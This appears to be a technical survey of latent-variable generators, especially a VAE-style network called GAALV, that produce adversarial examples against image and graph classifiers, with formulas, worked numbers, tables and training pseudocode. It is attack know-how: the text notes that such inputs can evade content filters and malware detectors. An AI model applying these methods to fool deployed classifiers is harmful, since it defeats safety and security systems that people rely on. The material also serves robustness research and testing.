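# Variational encoder-decoders and other latent-variable models as generators of adversarial examples

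## Adversarial examples, trained generators and variational autoencoders

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong, while its true label stays the same. In the standard illustration, each pixel of a photograph changes by an amount too small to see, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now misclassifies it, often with high confidence. Attackers can use such inputs to get past a content filter or a malware detector. Engineers use them to find where a model is fragile and to train it on harder data.

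Most methods for making adversarial examples run a new search for every input. Others train a second neural network, the generator, to output the alteration or the altered input itself. After training, the generator handles a new input in a single pass. Many generators also take a random code, the latent variable, so they can produce many different alterations of the same input. Designs for such generators come from variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs), normalizing flows and diffusion models.

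### The attack as a constrained problem

The target model f is the classifier that the attacker wants to fool, x is a clean input and y is its true label. The attacker looks for a changed input x' with f(x') ≠ y and with Δ(x, x') small, where Δ measures the distance between two inputs. For images, the attacker usually adds a perturbation δ to the input, so x' = x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if f outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because f must output a particular wrong label t.

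Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the targeted version for images as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The condition on the pixels keeps the result a valid image. An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they moved the condition on f into the objective as a penalty, minimised c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), and searched over the constant c. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it is large when the model's answer is far from the given label. Later authors often fix a budget ε instead and look for the perturbation with Δ(x, x') ≤ ε that most increases the loss on the true label.

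For images, Δ is usually a norm of the perturbation δ. Carlini and Wagner (2016) list three common ones in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. If one pixel of a grey image changes by 0.5, the three distances are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If a hundred pixels change by 0.05 each, they are 100, 0.5 and 0.05. The L2 distance is the same in both cases, though a person might well notice only the single bright dot.

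The mathematical formulation includes no check that the true label is unchanged. A small Δ serves as a proxy, on the assumption that a person would give two nearby inputs the same label. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance of this kind matches human perception perfectly.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the target model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how fast the loss would change if each pixel changed. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A common workaround is to train a surrogate model on the target's outputs and attack the surrogate, hoping that the resulting examples transfer, meaning that they also fool the target.

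*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "semi-whitebox" for an attack that needs access to the target model only while a generator is being trained. That access must include the target's gradients, which the training uses. The term is easy to confuse with "grey-box", which surveys such as *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) use for attacks where the attacker has only partial knowledge of the target, such as its architecture but not its weights.

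In all these settings, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the target model errs or, in a targeted attack, gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. Studies differ in which inputs they attack. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner attacked only images that the model had classified correctly, because otherwise the model's ordinary mistakes would have counted as successes.

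### Searching afresh for every input

The cheapest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss L once and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

They argue that this crude step works because neural networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by ε·m·n. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. For an image of 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the shift is about 3.9. Computing the step takes only one forward and one backward pass through the target model. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a step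 with ε = 0.25 (on a scale where 1 is the full range of a pixel) made a simple classifier misclassify 99.9% of the images and a stronger network 89.4%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the allowed set around x. For an L∞ limit of ε, Π clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started this search from random points inside the allowed set and saw the loss level off after a small number of steps. When they used 100,000 starting points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone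 will do much better, though they acknowledge that isolated maxima with higher loss may exist. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, and each restart repeats all the steps.

The perturbations found from different restarts had similar losses, but they were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set and nearly orthogonal to each other. A single image therefore has many unrelated adversarial perturbations, which gives a generator a varied distribution to learn.

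Carlini and Wagner went back to minimising the distance. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ ),

where the scores are the model's raw outputs for x + δ, before the last layer turns them into probabilities. While some other class outscores the target t, the second term is positive. With κ = 0, their usual setting, it drops to zero once t draws level, and a larger κ demands a wider lead. A change of variables through the tanh function keeps every pixel legal without clipping. The constant c needs a search of its own, since a value that is too small leaves the label unchanged and one that is too large produces a bigger perturbation than necessary. In comparing objective functions they ran 20 rounds of binary search over c with 10,000 optimiser steps in each, which comes to 200,000 gradient steps for one image. Most images needed far less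 (1,000 steps per round usually got close to the optimum), and none of their attacks took longer than a few minutes per input.

The extra computation makes the attacks more reliable. Carlini and Wagner tested attacks on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, with a wrong target class picked at random. FGSM reached the target 42% of the time, even though they searched for the best ε for each image. An iterated version of FGSM, closely related to PGD, reached it every time, and the largest pixel change averaged 0.19. Their own L∞ attack also reached it every time, with an average of 0.16. On ImageNet, FGSM reached the target 2% of the time.

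### Paying once for a network

A per-input attack has to start its optimisation again for each new image, but a trained generator retains what it learned from earlier ones. During training, the generator produces a perturbation for each input in a batch, and the frozen target model scores the perturbed inputs. The gradient is then backpropagated through the target model to update the generator's weights, whereas a per-input attack would use it to change pixels. Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019), in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling*, call this amortisation. The attacker trains the generator once and then needs only one forward pass through it for each new input, including inputs not used in training.

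Xiao and colleagues reported that AdvGAN, their GAN-based generator, made 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation-based attack. These figures exclude the time needed to train the generator. If training took three hours, the generator would save time overall against the optimisation-based attack after about 1,000 images. Against FGSM it would need at least 180 million, because it saves at most 0.06 seconds per 1,000. Speed is therefore a good reason to prefer a generator to a long search but a poor reason to prefer one to FGSM, over which it has to be justified by success rate or variety. The comparison with long searches is also imprecise. Carlini and Wagner made one of their attacks 10 to 100 times faster just by running many copies in parallel, and they declined to publish exact run times because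 they thought an unfair comparison would be worse than none.

Bose and colleagues also argue that a per-input search yields a single perturbation or a small set of similar ones. However, Mądry and colleagues found very different perturbations by restarting their search. The argument is stronger when it is about computation, because each further perturbation requires another complete search, whereas a generator with a random input needs only another forward pass.

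Among the first feed-forward generators were the Adversarial Transformation Networks of 2017, and they had no random input. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g that takes x and outputs x'. Over the training images, they minimised the sum of

β · d(g(x), x) + d( f(g(x)), r(f(x), t) ),

where d is the L2 distance and f(x) now stands for the classifier's full list of class probabilities. The first part keeps the output near the input. The second pushes the classifier's answer towards a doctored version of its original answer, in which the function r has moved the target class to the top and left the others in order. If the classifier had ranked an image of a 3 as 3, 8, 5 and so on, then after the network for target 7 has altered it the ranking should begin 7, 3, 8, 5. Baluja and Fischer wanted to preserve the rest of the ranking so that the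 image would change no more than it had to. The procedure needs no true labels, only the classifier's outputs and the gradients that pass through it.

They tried two designs. In one, the network computes a perturbation and adds it to x; in the other, it redraws the entire image. On MNIST they trained ten redrawing networks, one for each target digit. With the closeness weight β at 0.010, the simplest architecture made the classifier output the target digit for 69.1% of test images, excluding images it already assigned to the target. With β at 0.001 the rate was 95.9%, but the digits looked less like the originals. Carlini and Wagner's searches had reached 100% on MNIST, but against a different classifier, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, one would expect a lower success rate when a single set of weights has to serve every input.

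The examples transferred poorly. One network succeeded on 82.5% of images against its own target model, but on 15.7% against a classifier that differed only in its initial weights. Across all four other classifiers, its success rate ranged from 7.7% to 28.9%. Training against three classifiers at once raised the rates on the two classifiers not used in training from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%.

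On ImageNet, networks that redrew the image succeeded more often than networks that added a perturbation to it, which tended to add roughly the same perturbation in the same place on every image. Training a generator took hours, whereas training the target model had taken weeks. Baluja and Fischer emphasize the diversity of their examples, and their pictures show it, but it comes largely from training many networks with different architectures and targets. Each network is deterministic, so if the x' it returns for a given x fails to fool the classifier, it cannot produce a different one.

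### The variational autoencoder

A generator with a random input could make further attempts, and the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling proposed in 2013, is a well-understood way to train such a network. In an ordinary autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the code z, and a decoder network rebuilds the input from z. In a VAE, the code is random.

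For each input x the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every dimension of the code, and these define a Gaussian distribution, q(z|x). The next step is to draw z from it. A bare random draw would block training, because no gradient can pass through it. The VAE therefore draws ε from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

z = μ + σ·ε.

With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8, a draw of ε = 1 gives z = 1.3, and a draw of ε = −1 gives z = −0.3. The randomness now comes from ε, and for a given ε the code z varies smoothly with μ and σ (raising μ by 0.1 raises z by 0.1), so ordinary backpropagation can adjust the encoder. The decoder then turns z into a distribution p(x|z) over inputs, in practice a reconstruction plus an assumption about noise. The code is usually much smaller than the input. For example, *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares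 and Valle, 2016) used 20 dimensions for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model as a whole gives to real data. That calls for an integral over every possible code, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, where the prior p(z) is usually a standard Gaussian, and the integral is usually intractable. For any encoder, however, this identity holds:

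log p(x) = E log p(x|z) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ).

E stands for the average over codes drawn from the encoder. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is never negative. The last term compares the encoder with the true distribution of codes given x, which is as hard to compute as the integral. Because this term is never negative, the other two terms together can never exceed log p(x). Together they form the evidence lower bound, which training maximises. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, use that name for the first term alone.

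The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder's output is close to x. If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed spread, this term equals the negative squared error, up to scaling and a constant. Computing the average exactly is impractical, so Tabacof and colleagues estimated it from a single draw of z.

The KL term pulls the encoder's Gaussian for each input towards the prior. In one dimension, with a standard Gaussian prior, it has a closed form:

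KL = ½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ).

The KL term is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. For μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8 it is ½ (0.25 + 0.64 − 1 + 0.446), or about 0.168. The shifted mean contributes 0.125 and the narrower spread contributes 0.043. When the code has several independent dimensions, their KL values add up. If σ shrinks to 0.01 while μ stays at 0.5, the KL term rises to about 4.23, so it heavily penalizes an encoder that adds almost no noise.

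The reconstruction and KL terms in a variational autoencoder's loss conflict. Reconstruction is easiest when each input has its own precise code, but the KL term is lowest when the encoder maps every input to the prior, so the code carries no information about the input. A good compromise fills the region around the origin with usable codes, so that after training one can set the encoder aside, draw z from the prior and decode it into a plausible new sample. Bose and colleagues turn this into an attack by having the decoder output a perturbation and adding a loss that falls as the target model moves towards a wrong answer.

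A separate literature uses much the same vocabulary but studies attacks on the autoencoder itself. Tabacof and colleagues distorted images so that a VAE would reconstruct a completely different picture, and found this much harder than fooling a classifier, because each gain in the attack required a proportional increase in distortion. Kos and colleagues describe three such attacks and a scenario in which two people use a shared VAE to compress the pictures they exchange, and the attacker chooses the image the recipient sees. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) surveys such attacks on both VAEs and GANs.

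## A variational network that outputs perturbations

GAALV is a generator with the structure of a VAE, except that its decoder outputs a perturbation where a VAE's decoder would output a picture. It has had several names. Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019), in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks Using Generative Models*, call it DAGAER, and in their workshop paper on graphs, *Graph Attacks with Latent Variable Noise Modeling*, they call it GALVN. Under each name it has the same four parts:

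- The encoder q(z|x) takes a clean input x and returns the mean μ(x) and the spread σ(x) of a Gaussian distribution over codes z.
- The decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution into a perturbation δ.
- The combination function c(δ, x) joins δ and x into the changed input x'. For images it is plain addition. For words it must also map the sum back to a word in the vocabulary.
- The similarity function Δ(x, x'), for images the L2 distance, plays no part in producing x' and matters only during training, as one term of the loss.

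Bose and colleagues describe the decoder as probabilistic and write it p(δ|z), but they compute δ as a deterministic function of z. All the randomness in the output therefore comes from sampling z.

### One image, step by step

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. An image passes through the generator as follows.

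| Step | Result | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | x | 3 × 32 × 32 |
| Convolutional layers of the encoder | feature maps | 128 × 4 × 4 |
| Two linear layers, side by side | μ(x) and σ(x) | 50 each |
| Draw from a standard Gaussian | ε | 50 |
| μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, number by number | z | 50 |
| Linear layer of the decoder | feature maps | 128 × 4 × 4 |
| Three layers that each double height and width | δ | 3 × 32 × 32 |
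| Addition | x' = x + δ | 3 × 32 × 32 |

The code size of 50 is the one Bose and colleagues list for their image experiments. They used DenseNet121, a much deeper convolutional network, so the feature map shapes here are only illustrative.

If the red value of one pixel is 0.62 and the decoder outputs −0.02 for it, the changed image has 0.60 there. A value of 0.99 with a perturbation of +0.03 would give 1.02, so an implementation also needs to clip the sum to the legal range of 0 to 1. A second attempt on the same image can reuse μ(x) and σ(x), and only has to draw a new ε, run the decoder again and add the new perturbation to the original image.

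### A code for the perturbation

In an ordinary autoencoder, the output depends on the input only through the code z, so z must contain everything the output shares with the input, from the outline of a truck to the texture of the road. GAALV adds the decoder's output to the clean image, so z only has to specify a change to the image. Bose and colleagues therefore call it a "perturbation code".

Because its output is added to x, the network doesn't have to reconstruct the image. A decoder that had to reconstruct 3,072 image values from 50 code numbers would blur the image. If its typical error were 0.05 per value, the L2 distance between x and x' would be 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8, even without any adversarial change. A perturbation that moves every value by 0.01 has an L2 length of only 0.55. With addition, a decoder that outputs zeros returns x exactly, so the attack can use the whole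 distance budget to fool the target model.

Baluja and Fischer had this problem when their networks redrew ImageNet photographs. The convolutional layers lost spatial detail as they shrank the image and could not restore exact edges, so the networks learned to smooth them. The resulting error limited how close the output could get to the original. It also affected where the adversarial changes appeared. In a picture of a dog, many of the networks barely changed the sky but substantially changed the edges of the face, where even a harmless reconstruction would have been inaccurate. Their perturbation networks preserved the original much better. One design with two large fully connected layers was too slow to learn to redraw images, but it learned to produce perturbations quickly.

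The effect of a small change to z also depends on what z represents. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017), Zhao, Dua and Singh use a z that represents the data. They find the code of x, add random noise to it, decode each noisy code into a new input, and widen the search until the target model's prediction changes. A small change to this z alters the content of the picture, such as the slant of a handwritten digit.

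When a latent space encodes perturbations, moving through it changes how the image is perturbed. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a conditional VAE, whose networks receive a second input as context, on pairs of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The clean image was the context, and they used no target model in training. In the resulting latent space, different types of corruption lay at different distances from the centre. Codes within a radius of 5 covered all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression in the data, while fog, frost and snow lay further out.

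Wong and Kolter found that the KL term averaged 69 when the context was the clean original, and 183 when they trained on pairs of corrupted images instead. A higher KL term means that the code departs further from what the context alone would predict. The difference indicates that, when the context is corrupted, the code supplies some of the information the clean image would have provided.

### What the decoder receives

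GAALV's decoder receives only z. The perturbation δ still depends on the image x, because the encoder computes the distribution of z from x, but all the information about x that reaches δ has to pass through the 50 numbers in z. A designer can instead give the decoder both z and x, or have it output x' directly rather than δ. The three designs compare as follows, where d is the decoder.

| Design | Changed input | Same z, different image | Decoder outputs zeros |
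|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation from the code | x + d(z) | same δ | x' = x |
| Perturbation from code and image | x + d(z, x) | δ can differ | x' = x |
| Whole input from the code | d(z) | same x' | black image |

A decoder that receives only the code z can brighten every image by the same amount or overlay one of many textures, depending on z. It cannot rotate an arbitrary image by ten degrees, because the perturbation would be the rotated image minus the original. That difference depends on every pixel, so the code would have to contain the entire picture. If the decoder also receives the clean image x, the code needs to hold little more than the angle. Wong and Kolter built such a decoder for handwritten digits, with special layers that use z to rotate, scale and shift x.

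The restriction also applies to fine patterns of noise. The perturbations that a smooth decoder with 50 inputs can produce lie on a surface of at most 50 dimensions in the 3,072-dimensional space of perturbations, and this surface is the same for every image. FGSM, by contrast, can flip the sign of the change at any pixel from one image to the next.

How much this matters depends on how far good perturbations differ between images. Against a linear classifier with two classes, they hardly differ. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, study a generator that receives the input, its label y and a random z, under a hard limit on the distance. For linear classifiers and an L∞ limit of ε, they derive the best generator:

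x' = x − y · ε · sign(w),

where y is +1 or −1 and w holds the weights of the linear classifier that best withstands such attacks. Here δ depends on the image only through its label. There are just two perturbations, so a code with a single bit would be enough. This generator needs no random input either, although Bose, Gidel and colleagues expect randomness to be necessary in general.

The gradients of a deep network change from image to image, so a decoder that receives only a short code could do worse against one. Baluja and Fischer's results suggest that the disadvantage may be modest, since their perturbation networks received the whole image but made little use of it. One network, trained to make the classifier output "soccer ball", added nearly the same faint piece of a ball to every image. The generator in *Code for Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*,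 a public code repository, receives no image and produces a perturbation for use on any image. GAALV would become this kind of generator if its encoder gave every image the same distribution over z, which the KL term favours on its own.

Giving the decoder the image as well as the code removes the restriction, but the decoder can then compute a good perturbation from x alone and ignore z, in which case every draw gives the same result. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) addresses this for a generator of the form x + g(z; x). A second network predicts z from the perturbation, and the generator's objective includes a bonus that grows as the prediction improves. If g ignored z, the perturbation would contain no information about it and the bonus would be low. The bonus is a lower bound on the entropy of the perturbations, a measure of how varied they are.

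GAALV has some protection against this without a second network. Its decoder gets information about the image only through z, so if it ignored z, it would output the same perturbation for every image. The encoder could still make σ so small that the random draw hardly affected z, but the KL term penalises that.

A decoder that produces the whole input can make changes that no fixed pattern added to an image could make, as long as the result is an image it can generate. However, it also introduces reconstruction error. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) encodes x with the frozen VAE of the image generator Stable Diffusion, optimises the code z and uses the decoded image as x'. Mangla (2019), in *AdvGAN++*, instead trained a generator to turn latent features into a complete adversarial image, and reports higher success rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than AdvGAN, which outputs a perturbation.

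Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet results also seem to favour generating whole images. They trained one architecture both to output perturbations and to redraw the image, and measured how often the classifier predicted the target class on 1,000 validation images. With binoculars as the target, the perturbation version succeeded on 66.0% of images and the whole-image version on 83.0%. The rates were 56.5% and 92.1% for soccer ball, 43.2% and 88.2% for zebra, and 0.2% and 88.1% for volcano, where the perturbation network had evidently failed to train.

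Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of network. A much larger perturbation network, with 234 million parameters instead of 3.4 million, reached 79.9% on binoculars, 78.8% on soccer ball and 85.6% on zebra, though it also failed on volcano. The comparison also keeps the training settings equal but not the distance from the original images. Since the perturbation networks preserved the images better, the others may have achieved their higher success rates partly by changing the images more.

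A decoder can also output a whole image while receiving the clean one to copy from, as Wong and Kolter's does for CIFAR-10. A linear layer expands the code into a single plane of 32 × 32 numbers. The decoder stacks this plane on the three colour planes of the clean image and passes the 4 × 32 × 32 block through convolutional layers that output the altered picture, so fine detail can reach the output without going through the code. GAALV's decoder could receive x in the same way, with the last layer's output treated as a perturbation.

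### Several gradient steps on each batch

Most training procedures take one gradient step on a batch of examples and move on to the next. In the workshop paper on graphs, Bose and colleagues report that it helped to stay with the same batch for longer. They took up to 40 gradient steps on it, and stopped earlier if the target model misclassified every example and δ was below a threshold. In pseudocode, the procedure is:

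```
for each epoch:
    for each batch of clean inputs x with true labels y:
        repeat at most 40 times:
            μ, σ = encoder(x)
            ε    = new draw from a standard Gaussian
            z    = μ + σ · ε
            δ    = decoder(z)
            x'   = c(δ, x)
            if f(x') ≠ y for every example and δ is below the threshold:
                go on to the next batch
            loss = misclassification loss + λ · Δ(x, x') + KL term
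            change the weights of encoder and decoder by one gradient step
```

λ is the weight of the distance in the loss. For graphs, where the attack alters each node's features, they trained the network for 200 epochs with codes of 50 numbers, λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01. They do not give the threshold's value, so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose one.

Like a per-input search, the inner loop keeps working on the same examples until the attack succeeds, but its steps change weights that all inputs share. What the network learns from one batch can therefore help with the next, though later batches can also undo it. An easy batch may need only a few steps before the loop stops, while a hard one uses all 40.

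Success under this rule also depends on only one random code per input. A different draw for the same input might leave the target model's answer correct, so success does not mean that the encoder has found a region of codes that all fool the target model.

The network can save computation only on inputs outside its training set. The graph experiments had 40 target nodes, which fit into a single batch at the listed batch size of 256. With one batch per epoch, training could take as many as 200 × 40 = 8,000 gradient steps. An attacker interested only in those 40 nodes would use less computation by running a search of a few hundred steps on all of them in parallel.

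### The deterministic version as a control

To see what the variational part contributes, Bose and colleagues also trained GAALV-AE, which replaces the variational autoencoder with a deterministic one. Its encoder returns a single code for each input without sampling, so the same input always receives the same perturbation. The code has 50 numbers, as in the full model. GAALV-AE resembles Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks, but its attack is untargeted.

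Comparing the two versions on a first attempt shows whether the variational design helps or hurts before the attacker uses repeated draws. On CIFAR-10, the deterministic version did slightly better than the variational one on the images it had trained on and clearly worse on new ones.

GAALV-AE is an imperfect control because it changes two things at once. A single code has no spread to compare with the prior, so removing the random draw also removes the KL term in its usual form. A difference between the versions could therefore come from the noise in z, the KL term's effect on the codes, or both. A third version with no noise but a penalty on the size of μ(x) would help separate these effects. The hyperparameter tables for images and text, but not the one for graphs, also list a "noise radius" of 0.2, defined only as the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. If this noise was added to GAALV-AE's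 codes during training, the control was not entirely deterministic at that stage.

GAALV-AE is also the only baseline that Bose and colleagues report for inputs not used in training. They omit PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack from this comparison, arguing that a per-input search cannot generalise to a test set. An attacker could still run either search on each test image, with more computation per image, and the results would have shown how much lower the success rate of a single forward pass is.

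## The training objective, term by term

Each gradient step in GAALV's training lowers a sum of three terms. For a batch of clean inputs, the objective to minimise is the batch average of

max( s(x', y) − highest score of any other class, 0 ) + λ · Δ(x, x') + β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

Here s(x', y) is the raw score that the target model gives to the true class y on the changed input x'. The expression with the maximum is the misclassification loss. The fixed weights λ and β set how much the distance and the KL term count relative to this loss.

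The distance and KL terms would both be zero if the decoder output a zero perturbation and the encoder returned the prior for every input. Only the misclassification loss pushes training away from that state. An ordinary VAE's reconstruction term opposes the KL term, but GAALV's distance term does not, because a zero perturbation has length zero whatever the latent code contains.

### The margin loss

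Bose and colleagues chose a max-margin loss because earlier work had found it robust to hyperparameter choice. Suppose the target model gives a photograph of a truck the scores 4.1 for truck, 3.6 for car and 1.0 for ship. The true class leads by 0.5, so the loss is 0.5. If a perturbation changes the scores to 3.8 for truck and 3.9 for car, the difference is −0.1 and the loss is 0. This is the untargeted form of the Carlini-Wagner penalty with κ = 0.

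While the loss is positive, only two scores affect it. Lowering the truck score or raising the car score by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.1, but a small change to the ship score has no effect. The gradient therefore favours whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, and that class can change as training goes on.

Because the misclassification loss has a floor at zero, its gradient vanishes once the wrong class leads. Without the floor, training would enlarge δ to extend that lead even on images that already fool the target model. Instead, the distance term shrinks δ until the wrong class barely leads. The examples therefore tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, where rounding the pixels or slightly retraining the target model could undo the attack. An attacker who wants a larger lead can lower the floor to −κ, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

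As the attack improves, the floor also shifts the balance of the objective toward the distance and KL terms. GAALV fooled its target model on 92% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and at that rate only about 20 images in a batch of 256 still have a positive attack loss, while the distance and KL terms act on all 256. Because the attack loss is averaged over the whole batch, these 20 or so images have little influence on the shared weights, which may be one reason the success rate stops short of 100%.

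### Targeted and cross-entropy losses

Bose and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, but they note that a different loss would make the attack targeted. For a target class t, the margin version is

max( highest score of any class other than t − s(x', t), 0 ).

With the original truck scores and ship as the target, this loss is 4.1 − 1.0 = 3.1. The untargeted loss on the same image is 0.5, which suggests how much more a targeted attack may have to change the scores.

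Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is another candidate. It is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to a given label. An untargeted attacker wants high cross-entropy for the true label, and so minimises log p(y|x'). With two classes, one can compare the losses by how fast each falls as the true class's score drops relative to the other's.

| Lead of the true class | Slope of the margin loss | Slope of log p(y given x') |
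|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.62 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.993 |

The cross-entropy gradient is weakest on images the target model classifies correctly with confidence and strongest on images it gets badly wrong. When the objective also penalizes distance, the attacker needs nearly the opposite. With λ = 0.1 and a lead of 5, a change to the image must reduce the lead by about 15 per unit of L2 distance to lower the sum, whereas under the margin loss a reduction of just over 0.1 is enough. Because log p(y|x') has no lower limit, the perturbation can keep growing after the image fools the model, as long as each step raises the wrong class's lead by enough to outweigh the distance penalty.

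Targeted cross-entropy, −log p(t|x'), is less prone to both problems. Its slope is close to 1 while the target class is far behind, and shrinks once that class has most of the probability. The slope never reaches zero, so the loss still pushes the example slightly past the boundary.

A hard limit on the distance, like the one in Bose and colleagues' *Adversarial Example Games*, also makes the lack of a lower bound less harmful, because it stops the perturbation from growing indefinitely.

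### A worked total

Take the truck image with its margin of 0.5, a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.8, and a one-dimensional code with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8, for which the KL term is 0.168. A length of 0.8 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image comes to about 0.014 per value, or between three and four steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With λ = 0.1 and β = 1, the objective is:

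| Term | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification loss | 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 |
| L2 distance | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.080 |
| KL term | 0.168 | 1 | 0.168 |
| Total | | | 0.748 |

If the perturbation grows to a length of 1.2 and the car score equals the truck score, the total falls to 0 + 0.12 + 0.168 = 0.288. If the perturbation grows further to 1.5, the total rises to 0.318, because the misclassification loss is already zero and the distance term keeps increasing.

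If all 50 dimensions of a GAALV code had μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8, the KL term would be about 8.4 and the total about 9.0. The KL term would then far exceed the most the attack could gain on this image, so minimizing the total would require most dimensions to stay close to the prior.

### The link to variational inference

Variational inference approximates a hard-to-compute distribution by minimising a KL divergence to it. An ordinary VAE approximates the true distribution of codes given an input. GAALV's encoder approximates a different distribution, which one can derive by holding the decoder and the target model fixed.

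For a given input x, every code z now has a definite loss, computed on the x' that the code produces:

ℓ(z, x) = misclassification loss + λ · Δ(x, x').

The problem is to find the distribution q over codes that minimises

F(q) = E_q[ ℓ(z, x) ] + β · KL( q ‖ p ),

where E_q is the average over codes drawn from q. The KL term is the average under q of log q(z) − log p(z), so both parts fit inside a single average:

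F(q) = β · E_q[ log q(z) − log( p(z) · exp(−ℓ(z, x)/β) ) ].

The product p(z) · exp(−ℓ/β) is positive everywhere, but its integral over z is generally not 1. Calling that integral Z(x) and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

q*(z|x) = p(z) · exp(−ℓ(z, x)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting q* into F leaves

F(q) = β · KL( q ‖ q* ) − β · log Z(x).

The last term does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are the same. The minimum is therefore −β · log Z(x), reached at q = q*. This argument requires Z(x) to be finite, and here it is at most 1 because neither the margin loss nor the distance can be negative.

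In a standard VAE, β = 1 and ℓ is the reconstruction loss −log p(x|z), so exp(−ℓ) is the likelihood p(x|z). By Bayes' rule, q* is then the true posterior p(z|x), and Z(x) is p(x). The attack replaces that likelihood with exp(−ℓ/β), so the ideal encoder is the prior reweighted to favor codes that fool the target model with a small perturbation.

The weight β acts as a temperature. Suppose that half of the codes, measured by the prior, fail on the truck image with a margin of 0.5 and a distance of 0.8, so ℓ = 0.58. The other half succeed at a distance of 1.2, so ℓ = 0.12. The ideal encoder then draws a successful code with the following probability:

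| β | Chance of drawing a successful code |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 10 | 51% |

The encoder that minimises the objective is not always the one with the highest success rate. At β = 1, an encoder that drew only successful codes would have a KL term of ln 2, or 0.693, and a total of 0.813. An encoder that ignored the image and drew from the prior would have a lower total, 0.35, even though half its attempts would fail. The lowest possible total is 0.324.

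This calculation holds the decoder fixed, but in practice the decoder is trained too. If it learned to turn both halves of the code space into successful perturbations of length 1.2, the encoder could use the prior with no KL penalty, and the total would drop to 0.12. The objective therefore favours decoders, if they exist, for which almost any code works on almost any image.

GAALV's encoder usually cannot match q* exactly either. It outputs a Gaussian with a separate spread for each dimension, while the codes that fool the target model might lie in several separate clusters. The shortfall is β · KL(q ‖ q*), and minimising a KL divergence in this direction often makes a single Gaussian cover one cluster and miss the others. Bose and colleagues suggest normalizing flows for future work. These can represent more complicated distributions, which would reduce this part of the error.

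#### No likelihood of the data

The evidence lower bound of a VAE is informative about data because p(x|z) is a probability density over inputs, which integrates to 1 over all x. The factor exp(−ℓ/β) is not normalized in this way. When the attack succeeds, ℓ is λ times the length of the perturbation, and for a given code GAALV's decoder produces the same perturbation for every image. The factor therefore has the same value for a photograph of a truck and a square of random noise, provided that the perturbation fools the target model on both.

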